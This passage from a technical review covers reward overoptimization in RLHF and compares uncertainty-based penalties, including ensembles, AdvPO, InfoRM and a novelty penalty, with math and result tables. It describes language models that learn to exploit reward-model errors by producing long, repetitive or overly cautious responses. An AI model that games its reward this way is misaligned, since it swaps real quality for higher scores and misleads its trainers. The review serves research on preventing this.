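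Developers use these scores to train a second language model by reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called PPO. Its responses improve at first, but later the score often keeps rising while true quality falls, because the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, such as long or repetitive ones. This is called *reward overoptimization* or reward hacking. Developers usually limit it by subtracting a penalty from the score, equal to κ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the language model from its starting version.

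Another remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Averaging alone is not pessimistic, because one model that badly overrates a response can still raise its average. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, saw significant overoptimization when they trained on an ensemble's average, and found that an uncertainty penalty eliminated it. But an ensemble needs more memory and computing time than a single reward model.

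### Training against the worst plausible head

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get the uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model. Their method, AdvPO, takes a trained model with head θ̂ and adds up the features of both responses in all N preference pairs:

M = λI + Σ [φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)ᵀ + φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′)φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′)ᵀ].

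The uncertainty of a new response is b√(φ(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x, y)), where b has the same role as β in the bandit theorem. M has to be inverted only once, so computing the uncertainty of each new response takes about d² operations.

The simplest use of this uncertainty is to subtract it from each score. That allows a different worst-case head for every response, although only one head is true. AdvPO instead searches the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b² for the single head that gives the language model's responses the lowest average reward. The robot controller of Lew and colleagues likewise kept one head throughout each simulated path.

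AdvPO measures this average relative to *reference responses*, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. Let g be the average feature vector of the model's responses minus that of the references. The model's average lead over the references under a head θ is θᵀg, and the head that minimises it is

θ̂ − b M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Substituting this head gives the closed-form objective that the language model maximises:

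θ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − κ · KL.

For example, let M be the identity matrix, and suppose two responses differ from their references by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Penalizing them separately would subtract b from each. The average difference is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so AdvPO subtracts only 0.71b. Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty never exceeds the average of the separate ones. But it protects only the average reward, so individual responses may still be badly overrated. A response that differs from the references in the direction opposite to g receives a bonus.

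Without references, g would be the average feature vector itself, and the penalty would favour features close to zero, which need not belong to good responses. With references, the penalty is zero when the model's average features match theirs. A model that matched the references would have a lead of zero under every head, so the best worst-case lead is at least zero. If the ellipsoid contained the true head and rewards were exactly linear, a model with the best worst-case lead would be guaranteed to do at least as well as the references on average, leaving aside the KL penalty.

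### A test with known rewards

Zhang and colleagues first replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 13 billion weights, so they could compute the true reward of any response. The gold model labelled the preference data, and they randomly mislabelled 30 percent of the pairs. They then trained a reward model with 7 billion weights on these labels and used its scores for PPO. They set κ to zero to provoke overoptimization.

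The test used Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model's score rose while the gold reward eventually fell, and the last-layer uncertainty grew as the gap between them widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, especially on TL;DR, and using five such models did not help. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the uncertainty stayed stable.

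This shows that the last-layer measure can be a warning sign of overoptimization, but not whether an interval of the stated width contains the gold reward. Both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow during training, so other quantities that do the same, such as the KL divergence, could also correlate with the gap.

### Win rates with human preference data

The second experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences and set κ to 0.05. GPT-4 compared responses to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. When its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. Each row of the table gives the first method's win and loss percentages, leaving out ties.

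| Comparison | HH: wins, losses | TL;DR: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |
| AdvPO against separate last-layer penalties | 36.0, 24.5 | 67, 30 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0, 30.5 | 77, 20 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5, 19.0 | 84, 16 |
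| Separate last-layer penalties against PPO | 33.5, 27.0 | 50, 30 |
| Separate last-layer penalties against the 3B ensemble | 39.5, 31.0 | 64, 26 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on TL;DR much of its advantage came from the references, since it beat its own version without references by almost the same margin as it beat PPO. When PPO also used references, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 to 39, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts.

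The bottom row is the closest comparison of last-layer and ensemble uncertainty, because both methods penalise each response separately. The last layer does better there, clearly on TL;DR and less certainly on HH. But the ensemble's members were less than half the size of the single reward model, so both their scores and their uncertainty estimates may have been worse.

### What the theorem leaves out

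Zhang and colleagues justify their uncertainty measure with Theorem 3.1, which states that with probability 1 − δ,

|r(x, y) − θ̂ᵀφ(x, y)| ≤ b√(φ(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x, y)) + constant.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. As in the proof for Neural-LinUCB, the true reward is θ*ᵀφ(x, y) plus a correction c(x, y) that is linear in the network's gradients. The constant is an upper bound on the size of c, but the theorem gives no value for it. AdvPO drops the constant because it is the same for every response.

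Dropping the constant doesn't change which responses count as most uncertain. The remaining term measures how well the preference data cover a response's features, so it can rank responses by novelty. But the constant is only an upper limit on c, which varies between responses. Suppose the constant is 1, and a response has a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Under AdvPO's measure, the lowest plausible reward is 2.8, but the true reward could be 1.8. Training favours responses with high scores, including those that score highly only because the model leaves out a negative c. Even if the ellipsoid contained θ*, the final model could then be 2 points worse than the references on average.

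The proof for the confidence ellipsoid is also incomplete. It assumes that the preference labels depend only on θ*ᵀφ, without the correction c, so it omits the bias that appears in the confidence lemma for Neural-LinUCB. The reward model's features and head are both trained on the same labels, which violates a condition of the standard theorem.

Another problem is that M is built from the features of single responses, whereas a preference label depends only on the difference between two responses' features. Suppose one feature is 1 for responses with a bulleted list and 0 for others. In 1,000 training pairs both responses have a list, and in all other pairs neither does. The labels contain no information about whether people like lists. But M includes 2,000 observations of the feature, so with λ = 1 and no correlation with other features, the uncertainty for that feature is only 0.022b. A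 matrix built from feature differences would correctly give b. The proof's bound on the head's error in the norm of M therefore cannot hold in general.

A valid radius would also be very large. The reward model in these experiments, LLaMA-7B, has 4,096 last-layer features. Suppose 150,000 comparisons have feature differences of length 1, spread evenly over all directions. For labels that are 0 or 1, the noise level is at most 0.5, and the proof divides by the slope of the logistic function, which is at most ¼. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, adapting the bandit theorem gives a radius of at least 244. The error bar on a difference in reward would then be about ±40 points, even though a lead of 3 points means a 95 percent chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues instead treat b² as a setting and choose it from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so their radius b is at most 3.9.

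### When the features hide the problem

M contains no information about which response people preferred. If the training data include many long responses and the reward model has wrongly learned that longer is better, a long response gets a high score and a small penalty. More data of the same kind would shrink the penalty further.

Feature collapse can also hide errors in the reward model. A repetitive text may get nearly the same features as a thorough answer, so it gets nearly the same high score and low uncertainty. Reinforcement learning makes such cases more likely because it searches for responses with high scores.

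Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found evidence of this weakness. They asked GPT-4 to mark responses with typical signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition, and plotted the responses in the reward model's feature space. In a standard reward model, unusual positions didn't reliably indicate hacking, so they trained InfoRM, which compresses its features to keep only information about preferences. In InfoRM's feature space, hacked responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

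InfoRM's penalty on a response with compressed features z is

γ√((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these features for responses written before reinforcement learning, and γ sets the strength. Miao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence set for a linear reward. The algebra is the same as in AdvPO: if the head lies in an ellipsoid with matrix Σ and radius γ, this is the most by which the response's lead over an average one can fall below the estimate.

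But Σ describes which responses were typical before training, not which feature directions the human labels cover. InfoRM also computes its reward with a small nonlinear network, so a confidence set for a linear head doesn't apply to that reward. The penalty is better understood as a limit on how unusual responses may become.

In tests with Llama2-7B on HH's helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with the penalty won 45.5 percent of comparisons against an ensemble that used the lowest score, and lost 16.7 percent. Without the penalty, it won 44.0 percent and lost 17.7 percent, so most of its advantage over the ensemble came from the new reward model. The penalty mattered more on prompts about harmful requests, where InfoRM with the penalty won 39.2 percent of comparisons against InfoRM without it, and lost 16.3 percent.

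### One formula for several penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable r and imagine an adversary who can change its distribution to make the reward lower. The adversary pays κ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The resulting pessimistic reward is

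−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)].

When κ is very large, the KL penalty prevents any change to the distribution of r, and the penalized worst-case reward equals the average. As κ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. If r is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, it is exactly m − v/(2κ), the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A Bayesian last layer gives such a Gaussian directly, so the KL coefficient would set how strongly variance is penalized, without further tuning.

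The scale of the error bars therefore matters. With κ = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the score by 2.5 points, and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it by 10. The Gaussian formula can also be far too pessimistic for an ensemble. If four models give a score of 2 and one gives −2, the exact formula gives −1.9 at this κ, but the Gaussian version gives −30.8.

The variance penalty also differs from a confidence set's penalty, which grows with the standard deviation. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues proposed both kinds of penalty, using a Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters. Hahami and colleagues apply their formula to each response separately. If a single Gaussian head with covariance V had to be used for all responses, as in AdvPO, the penalty would be gᵀVg/(2κ).

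The derivation doesn't show that the original distribution is right. Hahami and colleagues say that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the posterior it is based on and that calibration is essential. A Bayesian argument in the same paper gives the opposite sign, m + v/(2κ), which rewards uncertainty. Pessimism is therefore a choice to guard against errors, and it doesn't follow from having a posterior.

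### Newer tests of last-layer uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on the same data. One was a Bayesian linear head on frozen features, with a matrix built from feature differences. The others were 20 small nonlinear heads on frozen features, eight LoRA adapters, and a method that randomly switches off features. The ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones, where a prediction is confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap.

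The linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the nonlinear heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of three preference datasets. Both methods with frozen features did well on networks already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, but on general-purpose language models they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the random-switching method, which also adapt the underlying network.

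These results don't establish coverage. *RewardUQ* sets the linear head's interval to half a standard deviation on either side. To save computation, it leaves the logistic slopes out of the matrix, which at least halves the standard deviation where data are plentiful. The interval then holds at most about 20 percent of the posterior probability under the full Laplace approximation. The study's calibration measure for bounds penalises intervals only when they are too narrow, so an infinitely wide interval would get a perfect score. The study did not train a language model against any of these rewards.

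In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure novelty without a confidence set. Using only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They subtract the network's squared prediction error from the reward model's score and test this on *best-of-N* selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

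| Task | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimization. But on the two harder tasks, choosing the most familiar response worked better than any method that used the reward model. The penalty must therefore measure something that predicts correct answers, not just uncertainty about the score. It may partly measure whether a response follows the required format. On one GSM8K problem, the penalty moved a correct response in that format from 976th to first place among 1,000, and on another it moved a long, incorrect response that ignored the format from first place to 996th.

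A larger predictor network almost halved the prediction error, from 0.242 to 0.127, but accuracy at N = 512 fell from 82.2 to 80.2 percent. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well, so the penalties for those responses shrank. They prove that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong conditions on the networks. They did not compare the penalty with an ensemble.

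Ensembles also have a proven guarantee, but in a different simplified setting. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) introduce PEPO, which splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one language model on each, without an explicit reward model. PEPO favours responses to which all the models assign high probability. The paper proves that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with, rather than every possible policy. The proof applies to finite sets of prompts and responses with no shared features, so it doesn't cover the neural version. That version still improved on the standard method in tests with models of 7 to 34 billion weights.
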